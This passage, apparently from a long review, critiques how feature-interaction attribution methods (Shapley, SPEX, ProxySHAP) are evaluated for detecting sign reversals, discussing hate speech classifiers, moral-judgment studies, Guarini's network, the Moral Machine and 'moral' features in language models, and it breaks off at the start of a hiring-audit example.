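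The function with products also contains strong reversals. Raising feature 11 from −1 to 1 adds 22 to the output when the other features have their case values, but subtracts 18 when they have their baseline values. In the other three functions, raising a feature never lowers the output. So the methods did best on the one function with reversals, but the score ignores direction. Archipelago squares each interaction before ranking it, and a detector that got every sign wrong would have scored equally well.

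Tsang and colleagues did check direction in another experiment, on a model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. They compared each method's most extreme scores for phrases with human ratings on a five-point scale from negative to positive. The correlation was 0.84 for Archipelago, 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor, 0.13 for Integrated Hessians and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. The low figures don't prove that the other three methods were wrong, because those methods measure only the non-additive part of a joint effect, while Archipelago measures the total. Human ratings are also a doubtful standard for judging explanations of a model, since if the model scores a phrase wrongly, a faithful explanation should differ from the human rating.

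A companion test compared the methods' scores for single words with the weights in a linear model of sentiment. Such a model gives each word the same weight in every text, so a method that correctly detected a reversal in a word's effect would lose points.

Thies and colleagues ran the largest recent benchmark, comparing estimators on 54 datasets of tables, images, texts and graphs. ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both few and many runs of the model. The previous best methods were ProxySPEX for few runs and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, for many. On 32 of the datasets, all tabular, they also tested the step that corrects for differences between the trees and the model. This step made pairwise estimates much better as the number of runs grew, but it could make estimates of larger interactions worse, even with many runs.

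The benchmark measures error by the squared difference from the correct value, with no extra penalty for a wrong sign. Estimating +0.1 for an interaction of −0.1 therefore gives a smaller squared error (0.04) than estimating −3.3 for an interaction of −3 (0.09), even though only the first estimate has the wrong sign. This is reasonable for a general benchmark, because a tiny interaction rarely matters. But whether a reason reverses depends on the sum of its main effect and its interactions, and that sum can be close to zero even when the terms are large.

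### Predicting the output when words are missing

For a large language model nobody knows the correct interactions, so researchers test predictions instead. Kang and colleagues define the faithfulness of an explanation as

R² = 1 − Σ(predicted − actual)² / Σ(actual − average)²,

where both sums run over altered copies of the input. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average output scores 0.

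The evaluation of SPEX used 160 film reviews and 100 questions from each of two reading tests, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP requires operations such as counting and sorting. A small classifier rated the reviews, and a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters answered the questions. For the questions, the output measured how likely Llama was to give its original answer after some of the text was removed. On 10,000 copies of each input with random parts removed, SPEX was up to about 20% more faithful than methods that give each feature a single number.

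Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX had a similar advantage over a linear fit, of 15% to 25%. Their reading tests used Llama models with 8 billion parameters. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs after the linear fit had stopped. This is good evidence that interactions account for a substantial part of how these models respond to missing text.

SHAP did much worse than the linear fit, with an R² below 0. This is partly because Shapley values must match the output exactly for the complete and empty texts, whereas the test uses texts with about half their words. In the invented model, which is small enough for exact calculation, predictions from the Shapley values have an R² of 0.92.

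The choice of test texts also limits what a high score can establish about reversals. A random copy of a 256-word review keeps about 128 words, and almost never fewer than 96 or more than 160. The test therefore rarely includes a review with only one word missing, which is the text an auditor needs to check whether that word counted against the film in that review.

Small effects barely influence the score either. In the invented model, the best weighted sum of cruelty and enjoyment has an R² of 0.962, and leaving out enjoyment lowers it only to 0.957. So we can't tell from the score whether an explanation describes enjoyment correctly.

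Kang and colleagues also ran a removal test, which uses an explanation to predict which features would change the output most if removed, then removes them and measures how much the output changes. For long inputs, SPEX found more influential features than the single-feature methods. But the predicted and measured changes are both absolute values, so an explanation that predicts a rise gets full credit even if the output falls.

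Another test used the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering each HotpotQA question. SPEX's ten strongest interactions contained a larger share of these sentences than those of two rival methods. In one text of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. This suggests that SPEX finds the relevant sentences, but the test again did not measure the direction of their effect.

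One case study by Kang and colleagues does report whether the effects were positive or negative. They gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so pulling the lever would achieve nothing and might strain a muscle. When asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the largest negative values to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". They suggest that the model had overlearned the original puzzle. This is plausible, and one could test it by replacing the trolley and lever with a runaway cart and a switch.

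### All 32 combinations of five components

When a system has few enough parts, researchers can run every combination, so they need no estimates. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did this for language-model agents, which work on a task in several steps. The features were five additions to the agent's prompt: planning instructions, tool access, a working memory, a reasoning format, and a request to reflect after each step. Liu ran all 32 combinations on 100 HotpotQA questions and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

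Adding reflection to tool use lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama from 0.284 to 0.212, but raised the score of the 70-billion version from 0.369 to 0.441. The effect also depends on the task, because the smaller model's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 0.22 to 0.33 when Liu added reflection to tool use.

For the smaller model on HotpotQA, a formula with one number for each component fits the results well but hides such changes. It accounts for 91.6% of the variation in the 32 scores. Tool use alone accounts for about 86%, partly because that component includes the instructions for submitting an answer. The formula gives reflection a value of about +0.006, and reflection's Shapley value is +0.004. But adding reflection to the 16 combinations of the other components raised the score in ten cases, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one, with effects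 ranging from −0.072 to +0.107.

Liu concludes that each component has a roughly constant effect, so developers can assess components separately, but also that no single ranking of the components is reliable. These conclusions are hard to reconcile. The second rests on comparing what a component adds to a small combination with what it adds to a larger one that contains the small one. In 18 of the 20 cases where the effect increased most, it went from negative to positive. These reversals are small next to the effect of tool use, so they are compatible with the overall fit. But the fit doesn't support the advice to assess components separately.

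A more serious problem is that the reversals may be partly due to chance. None of the 20 cases is statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple comparisons. Liu also repeated some combinations with ten random seeds, but only for the smaller model. The table shows the effect of adding reflection.

| Reflection added to | 8 billion, one run | 8 billion, average of ten runs | 70 billion, one run |
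|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool use** | −0.072 | −0.040 | +0.072 |
| **Tool use and memory** | +0.024 | −0.034 | +0.019 |
| **Tool use and reasoning** | +0.054 | +0.005 | +0.050 |
| **Tool use, planning and reasoning** | +0.107 | −0.011 | +0.054 |
| **All four other components** | 0.000 | −0.004 | −0.057 |

The harm that reflection did to tool use alone persisted across the ten runs, but its large benefits in other combinations disappeared. On average, reflection was harmful or made almost no difference in all five rows, so a single run would have suggested reversals that mostly disappear when the test is repeated. The contrast with the larger model is less certain because Liu ran that model only once.

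Interference between components also shrank in a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.396 with tool use alone and 0.398 with all five components. An interaction measured on one model is therefore poor evidence of how the same components interact in another.

### Odd inputs and changing answers

Liu could remove a component and still have a normal prompt, but removing a word from a sentence usually leaves something no one would write. The model may then respond to the oddity instead of the loss of the word. SPEX replaces missing words with a placeholder for unknown words. Other methods insert a different word, which can have an effect of its own. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* gives an example from a model that classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. One comparison measuring the effect of "plot" used "plot is fun but brief", which the model gave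 a 3% probability of being negative. Replacing "plot" with "practice" raised the probability to 51%. The increase is due largely to "practice", but the comparison makes "plot" seem to make the review much less negative.

Interactions are especially vulnerable to this problem because each one combines the outputs for several altered texts. Calculating the interaction between two features requires one text without the first feature, one without the second, and one without both. If any of these texts is unnatural, the calculation can produce an interaction that does not exist in ordinary writing or give a real one the wrong sign.

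Another threat is that language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows how this affects the Shapley value. Shapley values sum to the right total because the output for each intermediate set of features is added once and subtracted once, which cancels it out. If the software queries the model again each time, the two outputs may differ and fail to cancel.

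For example, suppose the invented model gives an enjoyed, harmless act +2 when the software calculates enjoyment's attribution, but +1 when it calculates cruelty's. Enjoyment then gets +0.5 and cruelty gets −7, so the sum is −6.5 instead of −7. Naudot and colleagues show that two other requirements still hold conditionally. If two features have equal measured effects in every combination, they get equal attributions, and a feature with no measured effect anywhere gets zero. Random variation makes either condition unlikely to hold exactly, even for features that the model treats alike or ignores.

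The simplest fix is to store the first answer for each combination and reuse it, which preserves all three guarantees. Naudot and colleagues warn, however, that users may then think the model is less random than it is. Averaging many answers for each combination makes the attributions more stable, but they still don't sum exactly to the total if the averages are recomputed each time.

Averaging repeated scores is more useful for detecting reversals than storing a single score for each act. Suppose the invented model's scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The effect of enjoyment on a cruel act is −1 on average, but it is the difference between two scores, so a single measurement has a standard deviation of about 1.4 and the wrong sign about 24% of the time. Storing the two scores would preserve the error. Averaging 25 answers for each act reduces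 the standard deviation to about 0.28, which makes a wrong sign very unlikely. The number of outputs in an interaction term doubles with each added feature, so larger interactions need more repetition to reach the same precision.

Naudot and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which GPT-4.1 mini suggested a disease from a list of symptoms. For lists of different lengths, attributions from stored answers stayed close to those from fresh answers, while attributions from removing one symptom at a time fluctuated more. The output was the similarity between the new answer and the original one, so a positive attribution means that a symptom helped keep the answer the same, which is different from being evidence for the disease.

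Even without any randomness, a trivial change in wording can reverse the sign of an interaction. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions, such as which of four animals does not lay eggs, and made small changes to the template around the question and options, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In this example, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only went from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from +0.52 to −0.06.

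When the new template changed the model's answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed their sign, and fewer than 7% kept both their sign and approximate size. When the answer stayed the same, most strong interactions still changed substantially. Yet the strongest 3% to 5% of terms alone closely reproduced the model's outputs for all masked versions of a question. An explanation can thus fit one prompt very well, while many of its signs change for another prompt with the same meaning.

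The features' own effects may have reversed less often, because an interaction term can change sign while a feature's effect in context, which also includes its main effect and other interactions, keeps the same sign. Qin and colleagues also found that interactions among few words were more stable than those among many, which is encouraging for studies of pairs. Still, an auditor should check a finding with several equivalent prompts before reporting that a model treats a consideration as changing sides.

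### From explanation to repair

Repair tests measure something that people want for its own sake, such as accuracy. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to decide which attention heads to remove from a Llama model that answered questions on American history. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that pass information between words. The researchers treated each head as a feature and the model's accuracy on practice questions as the output. On new questions, the model was more accurate when they chose the heads to remove with ProxySPEX than when they used a linear fit or took the best of 5,000 random choices.

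Unlike the removal test, this test is sensitive to direction. If an explanation wrongly implies that a group of heads is dispensable, removing them makes the model worse. But the result depends on the group as a whole, so it doesn't verify the sign of each interaction.

In hate speech detection, getting a word's valence wrong does practical harm. Words such as "Muslim" and "gay" are neutral in most texts but part of the abuse in some. In Dancy's terms, an abusive context is an enabler because it makes an otherwise irrelevant word count towards a verdict of hate speech. A classifier that counts the word everywhere will censor ordinary discussion of the groups it should protect.

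Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, found this fault in classifiers based on BERT, an early language model. They trained one set on 24,353 posts, 2,027 of them hate speech, from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and another on sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Abuse of certain groups is so common on these sites that a group's name is a useful clue to hate speech there, and the classifiers learned to rely on it. One flagged a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred between black Africans as hate speech.

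To measure this reliance, Kennedy and colleagues used a method called sampling and occlusion. For each word, it works as follows:

1. A language model replaces the neighbouring words with others that would fit, while the rest of the text stays the same.
2. The classifier scores the new text with the word present and again with a blank in its place.
3. The method repeats this for many sets of neighbours and averages the differences.

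Sampling and occlusion scores a word w as φ(w) = E[s(x) − s(x without w)], where s is the score for hate speech minus the score for its absence, and E is the average over the sampled neighbours. Kennedy and colleagues treat this average in-context effect as the word's importance independent of its context. Plain occlusion omits the sampling and measures the effect in the text as it stands. In Tsang and colleagues' comparison, the sampling and occlusion method had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of phrases, second only to Archipelago.

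On the Gab posts, the 20 words with the highest average importance included slurs, as one would hope, but also "muslim", "islam", "jews" and "mexican". The researchers then trained the classifiers again with a penalty on 25 such group words, taken from the most heavily weighted words in a simpler classifier. The quantity to minimize was

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²,

where L′ is the usual measure of classification error, the sum runs over the group words in a text, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

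Pushing the average towards zero still allows the word to matter in some contexts. Suppose a word adds 4 to the score in 5% of contexts and nothing in the rest. Its average is 0.2, so the penalty is 0.04α. For a word that adds 4 in every context, the penalty is 16α, 400 times as much. The method therefore mainly discourages treating the word as a reason in every context. A penalty on plain occlusion is less selective because it also applies in full to texts where the word is part of the abuse.

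After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by importance and "islam" fell 882. Words such as "poisoned", "infection" and "blamed" rose. To count false alarms, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the group words and assumed that none was hate speech. In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) later repeated much of the experiment, starting from the original code. The table gives both teams' results for classifiers trained on Gab. The detection score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags.

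| | Detection, original | False alarms, original | Detection, replication | False alarms, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No correction** | 67.9 | 22.2% | 60.1 | 29.5% |
| **Group words deleted** | 63.4 | 10.2% | 57.8 | 15.7% |
| **Penalty on plain occlusion** | 64.1 | 10.6% | 56.5 | 9.8% |
| **Weak penalty on sampling and occlusion** | 69.5 | 16.8% | 64.2 | 25.4% |
| **Strong penalty on sampling and occlusion** | 66.7 | 9.9% | not tested | not tested |

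In the original experiment, the strong penalty cut false alarms by more than half and lowered detection by about one point. Deleting the group words reduced false alarms almost as much but lowered detection by more than four points, presumably because the classifier could no longer recognize abuse that depended on those words. Both measures are needed because a classifier that never flagged anything would raise no false alarms.

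The replication supports the general pattern on Gab, although every method had lower detection scores than in the original. The weak penalty again improved both measures, but it reduced false alarms by only 4 percentage points, less than the typical variation between runs. Purohit and colleagues did not test the strong penalty on these data, so the original's most impressive figure remains unconfirmed.

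In the original study, the strong penalty reduced false alarms on Stormfront from 7.7% to 4.6%. Purohit and colleagues say they reproduced two of four claims, including this improvement, but false alarms rose slightly in their own figures, from 8.1% to 9.1%. They add that time limits kept them from running the method as often as they wanted. The penalty seems to help when a classifier relies heavily on group words, as on Gab, but its benefit is uncertain when there are few false alarms to begin with.

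Purohit and colleagues also tested the methods on a new set of Twitter posts. The strong penalty raised the detection score from 51.6 to 66.4, and the share of flagged posts that were actually hateful rose from 49% to 81%. The penalty on plain occlusion scored slightly higher, at 69.1. These results support the view that the classifiers relied too much on group words. They are weaker evidence that sampling and occlusion is accurate, because penalizing a cruder measure of the same words improved the classifier at least as much.

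## Reversals in human and machine moral judgments

Kennedy and colleagues had to correct their hate speech classifiers because words like "muslim" are part of the abuse in some posts but harmless in most. If such changes in a word's role were rare, and full reversals even rarer, additive explanations would seldom mislead anyone.

How rare reversals are depends largely on what the features represent. The word "without" reverses constantly, since it makes a drive sound worse in "without a seatbelt" and better in "without hitting anyone". A fact such as "it causes undeserved suffering" may never reverse, as several philosophers have argued. Most facts that people mention when judging an act fall somewhere in between. None of the studies below counts reversals, so they offer only indirect evidence of how common reversals are. The oldest evidence concerns how experts combine information.

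### Experts who seem to add

Many clinical psychologists in the 1950s believed that they read each test score in the light of the others. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, tested this on one psychologist, who had rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. The psychologist said he treated the scores for "change" and "affiliation" as a pair, which affected his rating only if both were quite high or quite low. Hoffman turned this account into a formula that multiplied the paired scores and gave extra weight to extreme ones. Its predictions correlated with the psychologist's ratings at 0.88, but those of a simple weighted sum correlated at 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

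This is a single case, and the comparison was not quite fair to the psychologist, because Hoffman's formula replaced four of the scores with two products instead of keeping the scores and adding the products. The result therefore counts against only one description of how the scores interacted. In Dancy's terms, the psychologist had described each score in the pair as enabling the other, which is not a reversal.

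Later research mostly agreed with Hoffman. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, cites his review with Bernard Corrigan and reports that weighted sums had been extremely successful at reproducing expert judgments when the cues were "conditionally monotone", meaning that a higher value of each cue predicts a higher outcome whatever the values of the other cues. Context may then change a cue's weight but not its direction. For example, Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, notes that patients with higher scores on a schizophrenia scale are more likely to be psychotic, no matter how they score on the other scales.

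When each cue always pushes a judgment in the same direction, a sum of the cues can fit well even if the size of each cue's effect depends on the others. In one experiment that Dawes describes, the experimenters drew ellipses and gave each a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stand for size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term in this formula multiplies two cues, so each cue's effect depends on the other two, yet an equally weighted sum of the three cues correlated 0.97 with the values.

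A smaller example shows why. Let a judgment equal x times y, where x and y are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. Raising x by 1 adds y to the judgment, so the effect of x is up to three times as large in some cases as in others, but it is always positive. The best weighted sum accounts for 92% of the variation. If x and y are instead equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, raising x increases the judgment when y is 1 and lowers it when y is −1, and the best weighted sum accounts for none of the variation. The interaction is equally strong in both versions, but in the first, each feature also has an average effect of 2, so the interaction changes the size of the feature's effect without reversing its direction.

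The researchers in these studies coded each cue in advance so that higher values pointed towards the outcome, and their models ignored any interaction that would reverse a cue. Dawes later chose the weights at random, keeping only their signs. For the first-year grades of psychology students at the University of Illinois, the judges' own predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Sums with random weights averaged 0.51, and sums with equal weights reached 0.60. The weights hardly matter once the directions are right. But coding the cues this way is like the atomist's replacement of "enjoyment" with "harmless enjoyment", so the success of these models is no evidence that reversals are rare among facts that nobody has recoded.

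A close fit does not rule out a reversal either. When the four kinds of act are equally common, the best weighted sum correlates at 0.98 with the invented model's scores, compared with 0.91 for Hoffman's psychologist. Hoffman warned that even perfect prediction would not reveal the mental process. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two crystals can have the same chemical composition but different structures.

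Researchers later used better models to find some context-dependence that weighted sums had not captured. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalyses judgments of mental disorder that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from clinicians. Models that included scatter, meaning how widely a patient's scores differ from one another, fitted these judgments better than a weighted sum. Scatter makes the effect of each score depend on the others, because raising a score increases scatter if the score is above the patient's average and reduces it if the score is below. If clinicians responded strongly enough to scatter, raising the same score would push their judgments in opposite directions for different patients, but the better fit doesn't establish that this happened.

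Birnbaum (1976) found that people who made predictions from several cues seemed to average the cues rather than add them. Averaging can produce reversals by itself. Suppose a judge takes the simple average of a neutral starting impression, valued at 0, and the values of all known facts. A mildly favourable fact with a value of 1 raises the judgment from 0 to 0.5. But if the judge already knows a strongly favourable fact with a value of 4, the judgment is 2, and adding the mild fact lowers it to about 1.67. A negative in-context effect can therefore come from how a judge combines reasons, even if every reason keeps its valence.

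### Shifting verdicts and reversing reasons

Factorial experiments are the most direct way to look for reversals in people's moral judgments. The experimenter varies two facts independently, such as cruelty and enjoyment, and asks people to rate all four versions of a story. The experimenter then checks whether enjoyment lowers the rating of the cruel act.

Averaging over people can hide a reversal. Suppose that for two thirds of the participants, as in the invented model, enjoyment lowers the rating of a cruel act by 1. The other third think that pleasure is always good and raise their rating by 2. The average effect is then zero, as if cruelty had merely stopped enjoyment from counting. An experimenter can separate the two groups by asking each participant to rate several versions of the case.

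*Morality is Contextual* studies the influence of context on a larger scale, but without a factorial design. Its researchers wrote 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six kinds of act, such as euthanasia, stealing and illegal protest. They asked 101 people to each choose "blame", "neutral" or "support" for a share of the scenarios. For each kind of act, a program then grouped the scenarios that had received similar answers. A language model described what the scenarios in each group had in common, and a statistical model learned how strongly each description predicted each group. Explicit consent, for example, moved cases of euthanasia towards a group that people mostly supported. The resulting system matched the majority's answer in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for language models that gave a verdict directly.

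This is good evidence that the same kind of act gets different verdicts in different contexts. It is much weaker evidence of reversals, because a verdict can change while every reason stays on the same side. If euthanasia counted −2 and consent +3 in every case, people would blame euthanasia without consent and support it with consent. The researchers also started from dilemmas whose moral status depends heavily on context, so their scenarios can't show how common context-dependence is among ordinary judgments.

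The design also rules out some possible reversals. It treats lying to comfort someone and lying out of self-interest as separate acts, which builds the purpose into the description, much as an atomist would. And because the language model wrote new descriptions for each kind of act, it is hard to compare a fact's weight in cases of stealing with its weight in cases of euthanasia.

The descriptions may also be inaccurate. The paper's worked example marks the feature "armed attacker" as present in the scenario "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night," although the sentence mentions no attack and no weapon except the farmer's. Such errors can hide a reversal. Suppose that half of all acts are cruel, and that cruelty is recorded wrongly for the same share e of cruel acts and other acts. Among the acts recorded as cruel, the average effect of enjoyment in the invented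 model is then −1 + 3e, so the reversal disappears from the data when a third of the records are wrong.

### Guarini's network

The philosopher Marcello Guarini looked for constant directions inside a neural network called the Moral Case Classifier. Dancy had suggested that such networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. In Guarini's cases, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, with various motives and consequences. The network receives each case one phrase at a time. Its 24 hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, build up a representation of the case, and a single output unit classifies the act as permissible or impermissible. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

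One group of cases came from the debate about abortion. In a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, kidnappers connect you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to accept letting someone die in order to escape an imposed burden like this one, but to reject killing someone for the same purpose. It classified all 33 test cases of each type this way.

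Guarini then tried to determine which way each factor counted. The network classified "Jill kills Jack" alone as impermissible, although he had never trained it on so short a case. To test the burden without the killing, he replaced the verb with a blank, which he had never given the network before. When this unspecified act resulted in freedom from an imposed burden, the network classified the case as permissible.

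Guarini treated each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space, with one dimension for each of the network's hidden units, and measured its distance from the permissible and the impermissible cases. Killing to escape an imposed burden was closer to the permissible cases, even though the network classified it as impermissible.

Guarini infers that killing always counts against an act and freedom from a burden always counts in its favour throughout the network, while their weights change. Freedom outweighs killing at the hidden units, but the reverse holds at the output. This is a form of atomism that allows weights to vary. He contrasts it with the view that killing-to-escape-a-burden counts against the act as an indivisible whole, with neither part contributing separately. That view does not easily explain why cases that share a part lie close together.

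His argument against the indivisible whole is persuasive, but it doesn't show that a fact always counts on the same side. As Dancy thinks, a fact can make its own contribution and still change sides with context. The verdicts are also consistent with this, as two sets of invented scores show. A positive score means the act is permissible.

| | Constant directions | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither factor** | 0 | 0 |
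| **Freedom from a burden, verb left blank** | +1 | +1 |
| **Killing only** | −3 | −1 |
| **Killing to gain freedom from a burden** | −2 | −2 |
| **Effect of freedom when the act is a killing** | +1 | −1 |

Both columns give the three verdicts that Guarini reports, but in the second, freedom from a burden makes a killing worse. The blank shows whether this freedom makes an act better or worse only when the act is unspecified. Finding its effect on a killing requires comparing the network's numerical outputs for a killing with and without it.

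Guarini has some evidence of this kind from the hidden units. Along the dimension in which the cases differ most, permissible cases lie to the left and impermissible ones to the right. Adding self-defence or freedom from a burden generally moves a case to the left, while adding killing or revenge moves it to the right. This makes it less likely that freedom from a burden changes sides between cases. But the tendency allows exceptions, and it concerns the hidden units rather than the output.

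The distances are weaker evidence. Guarini used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a group is spread. Suppose that on a single dimension the permissible cases have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 4, and the impermissible ones a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A case at 0 is one standard deviation from the permissible mean and two from the impermissible mean, so it counts as nearer the permissible cases, although the impermissible mean is closer in a straight line. The distance also uses all 24 dimensions, while the output unit may give some of them almost no weight. The mismatch between distance and verdict can therefore arise without any change in the weights of killing and freedom. Guarini accepts that another measure of distance might give different results.

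He also argues that if facts had no general tendency to count one way, a network would have to store the answer to every case separately and could never classify a new one. But learning requires a regular pattern, and that pattern can include reversals. A network that learned the invented model's formula, including the rule that enjoyment makes cruel acts worse, could apply it to cruel acts it had never encountered.

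The most serious problem is that Guarini chose the labels. Fixed weights can reproduce his verdicts on killing, letting die and imposed burdens, so a network that learned constant directions from them would only be reproducing a pattern already in his labels. He also chose phrases, such as "revenge", "self-defence" and "many innocents suffer", that already specify what makes a motive or consequence good or bad. By Cullity's reasoning, such facts are unlikely to reverse. The experiment shows that a network can classify cases in a way that fits constant directions, but it provides almost no evidence about how often people's judgments fit them. Guarini himself says that more complex systems may differ.

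He gives a better argument about people's judgments, using three cases. A man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people inside will die unless he moves. In the first, they have to kill him to get out. In the second, they have to wound him gravely, and in the third, they only have to ask him to make an effort. Even someone who thinks the killing is permissible will probably find it more like the wounding than like the request. The best explanation is that killing still counts against the act but saving many lives outweighs it. So a verdict of "permissible" is not evidence that killing has stopped counting against the act, let alone that killing now counts in favour of it.

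### One number for each character

Larger datasets contain real choices, which avoids the problem of a designer's labels. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million decisions from people about which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small network on some of these decisions. For each dilemma, the network receives counts of 23 character types in each group. Its predictions matched people's choices 77% of the time.

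To find out how each character influences the network's outputs, the researchers generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and fitted a linear regression to those outputs. Including a pregnant woman in a group raised the probability of saving that group by 12 percentage points on average, while including a criminal lowered it by 10 points and including a cat lowered it by 5.

The regression holds the size of each group constant, so the negative effect for criminals measures what happens when a criminal replaces someone else. Suppose the network gives 1 point for saving a man and 0.4 for saving a criminal. Replacing a man with a criminal then lowers the group's total by 0.6, even though adding a criminal would raise it by 0.4. A negative average effect therefore does not mean that the network treats a criminal's life as a reason to let the group die. Each effect is also an average over all the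 dilemmas, so it can hide changes of sign between them.

In a result that bears more closely on additivity, Goel and colleagues compared characters in pairs to give each a fixed weight, then predicted the network's choices by adding up the weights in each group. The network agreed with these predictions in 92.1% of 350,000 real dilemmas, while always giving the more common answer would have agreed with them in 77.7%. So fixed weights reproduce most of this network's choices. The other 7.9% aren't necessarily reversals, since a second child might add less than the first. Reversals could also occur among the 92.1%, because an effect can change sign without changing the choice.

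These dilemmas are also unlikely to reveal reversals. Their features are mostly kinds of potential victim, and few reasons are as constant as saving someone's life. The dilemmas don't include facts such as whether somebody would enjoy the outcome.

The researchers also explained single decisions by combining the network's attention to each character with the output's sensitivity to that attention. The method sets negative values to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1, so no character can appear as a reason against the choice. In a dilemma between three men and three criminals, the criminals received 0.27, by far the largest value mentioned. This shows that the criminals mattered, but not whether they counted for or against the choice. Male and female doctors received 0.03 each, although the dilemma included no doctors. This is possible because the network also receives a count of zero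 for every absent character.

### What a "moral" component responds to

Researchers also try to trace a language model's verdicts to parts inside it. They may label a part moral because it is active when the model makes moral judgments, and then conclude that it caused the verdict. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examines whether such labels are correct in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

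The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one to three word pieces, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Some pairs differed morally, others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and a third group differed only in how good a thing or situation was. Five people who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 passed. The researchers added "is morally" or just "is" to each phrase and had the models complete it. They measured the verdict as the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative words, such as "wrong".

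Some of the model parts they studied were sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that describes a model's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned list. These differ from the features of an input, which are facts about the case. An earlier search had selected the sparse autoencoder features whose activity distinguished moral phrases from neutral ones, but the moral prompts in that search all ended in "morally" and the neutral ones in words like "typically".

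When the researchers swapped these endings in one small Llama model, the features' activity depended mainly on the ending. Their average activity on moral phrases fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the prompt ended in "typically", and on neutral phrases it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the prompt ended in "morally". The new pairs confirmed this for all 14 of the learned lists. With "morally" at the end, a phrase about a harvest produced 70% to 99% as much activity as a moral one, depending on the list. Without the word, the features were nearly inactive even on moral phrases.

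An attribution that credited a verdict to these features could be numerically correct and still mislead. If the baseline prompt lacked the word "morally", much of the credit would reflect the wording of the question, and hardly any would reflect the act. A reader who saw a large number beside "moral feature" would naturally conclude that the model had recognized something morally important about the act. To justify the label, researchers need control prompts that contain "morally" but have no moral content.

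The lists may also have missed features that respond to moral content. They captured very little of what changed inside the models between the two versions of a pair, so the result is a warning about these features and does not show that the models lack moral ones. All of the models could identify the relevant standard. For 81% to 92% of the phrases, they gave the annotators' choice the highest probability among five possible completions of "is a matter of".

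Liga and colleagues also tested attention heads. They ran the worse version of each pair with one head's output copied from the better version, and recorded how much the verdict moved. In each model they had already selected ten heads that seemed especially important for moral verdicts. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect whether the standard was moral or not. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. Disabling the ten heads reduced the models' preference for the better version by 23% for moral pairs with "morally" in the prompt, and by 28% for pairs about other standards. The heads therefore contribute to moral verdicts as part of a general mechanism for judging good and bad.

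The effect that seems specific to morality was small. In eight of the models, the researchers identified and removed a pattern of activity linked to moral words. In seven of these, the preference on moral pairs fell by 2% to 11%, more than it did on the other pairs.

None of this tests for reversals. The shares don't show whether a head raised or lowered the verdict, and the pairs don't vary two facts independently. A test would need four phrases, such as enjoying feeding a stray cat, not enjoying feeding one, enjoying tormenting one, and not enjoying tormenting one.

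The shared mechanism also makes it harder to establish which fact modifies the other, because doing so requires a separate internal signal for each. Liga and colleagues found that adding a single pattern of activity moved moral, practical and aesthetic verdicts in all 14 models. If enjoyment and cruelty both affect the verdict through that pattern, researchers would have to look for their separate contributions before the model combines them.

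## Auditing decisions in which reasons may change sides

Researchers may have to look inside a model to establish which fact modifies which. But most audits only have to determine how the model's decisions respond to a feature in different contexts, which an auditor can do by running the model. Audits go wrong when the auditor instead infers from an attribution, or an average of attributions, that the feature always counts the same way.

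### A bias that averages to nothing

Suppose a company uses one model to screen applicants for technical jobs and care jobs. An auditor takes a large set of applications, half for each kind of job, and runs the model on each one twice, changing only the applicant's sex. The table gives invented figures for the share of applications that lead to an interview.

| | Man | Woman | Effect of being a woman |
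|---|---|---|---|
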